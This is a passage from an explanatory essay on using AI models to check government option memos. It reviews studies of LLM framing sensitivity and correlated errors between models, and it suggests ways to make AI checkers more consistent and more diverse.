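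In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave the models choices like the disease problem. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording described losses rather than gains. Letting them read more about the options narrowed most of these gaps, but only 2 of 18 met the researchers' standard for a small gap. Most of the extra details also counted against the gamble, so they may have given the models new reasons to choose the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording.

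However, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* and found that framing and the order of options strongly affected conversational models but barely affected reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems such as mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the reasoning models barely affected in that study, yet its advice changed in 32.6% of cases in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference. Ge and colleagues offered gambles with stated payoffs, so a model could calculate which was worth more on average. Zhang and colleagues asked for advice on decisions where most of the consequences had no numbers attached, as in many option memos.

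In a smaller test with three models, Zhang and colleagues found that stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure cut how often the models' answers changed with the wording from 34.2% of cases to 6.7%. The lower figure is about how often the models changed their answers when asked exactly the same question again. Telling the models to allow for the wording cut the rate only to 22.8%. A department that uses an AI checker should therefore put both figures in the memo instead of just warning the checker about framing. This makes the checker more consistent, though not necessarily right.

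The department can also have the checker write its own list of options from the minister's original request before it sees the memo, so that the drafter's list can't influence the checker's.

### Why similar models may miss the same option

A checker is of little use if it has the same gaps as the drafter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model that graded another's answers also marked their shared errors as correct. In the same way, a checker that doesn't think of upstream storage will approve a flood memo that leaves it out.

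Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on the chosen baseline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The same caution applies here, because an event that surprises one sensible forecaster will usually surprise the others too.

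Repeated drafts from one model are probably even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), errors from copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10/(1 + 9 × 0.68)).

If each draft has an independent one-in-five chance of including storage, a minister who asks for ten drafts will probably see it at least once. But a model that always suggests storage for one valley in five, and never for the others, includes it at the same average rate. Ten drafts per valley from that model would include storage for only 20% of valleys.

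Asking for a longer list may turn up more options than repeating the question. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, some answers contained several comparisons. Of the 37 different comparisons, 26 appeared only in these longer answers, though five models gave most of the longer answers.

These studies measured wrong answers, forecasts and metaphors, so they are only indirect evidence about missing policy options. But they are a good reason to choose checkers who know different things. For example, a farmer in the valley may think of flooding the fields when three AI models do not.

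### An option nobody has thought of

Comparing lists works only if the missing option is on one of them. If no official, engineer, farmer or AI has thought of a scheme, an official who says he dropped nothing else is telling the truth, and the records will look normal. The fish calculation may suggest that two more options exist, but it can't identify them. When two schemes seem about equally good, the minister can at least choose the one that is easier to undo. If someone thinks of a better idea next year, she can switch off traffic lights but can't recover £2 million spent on an underpass.
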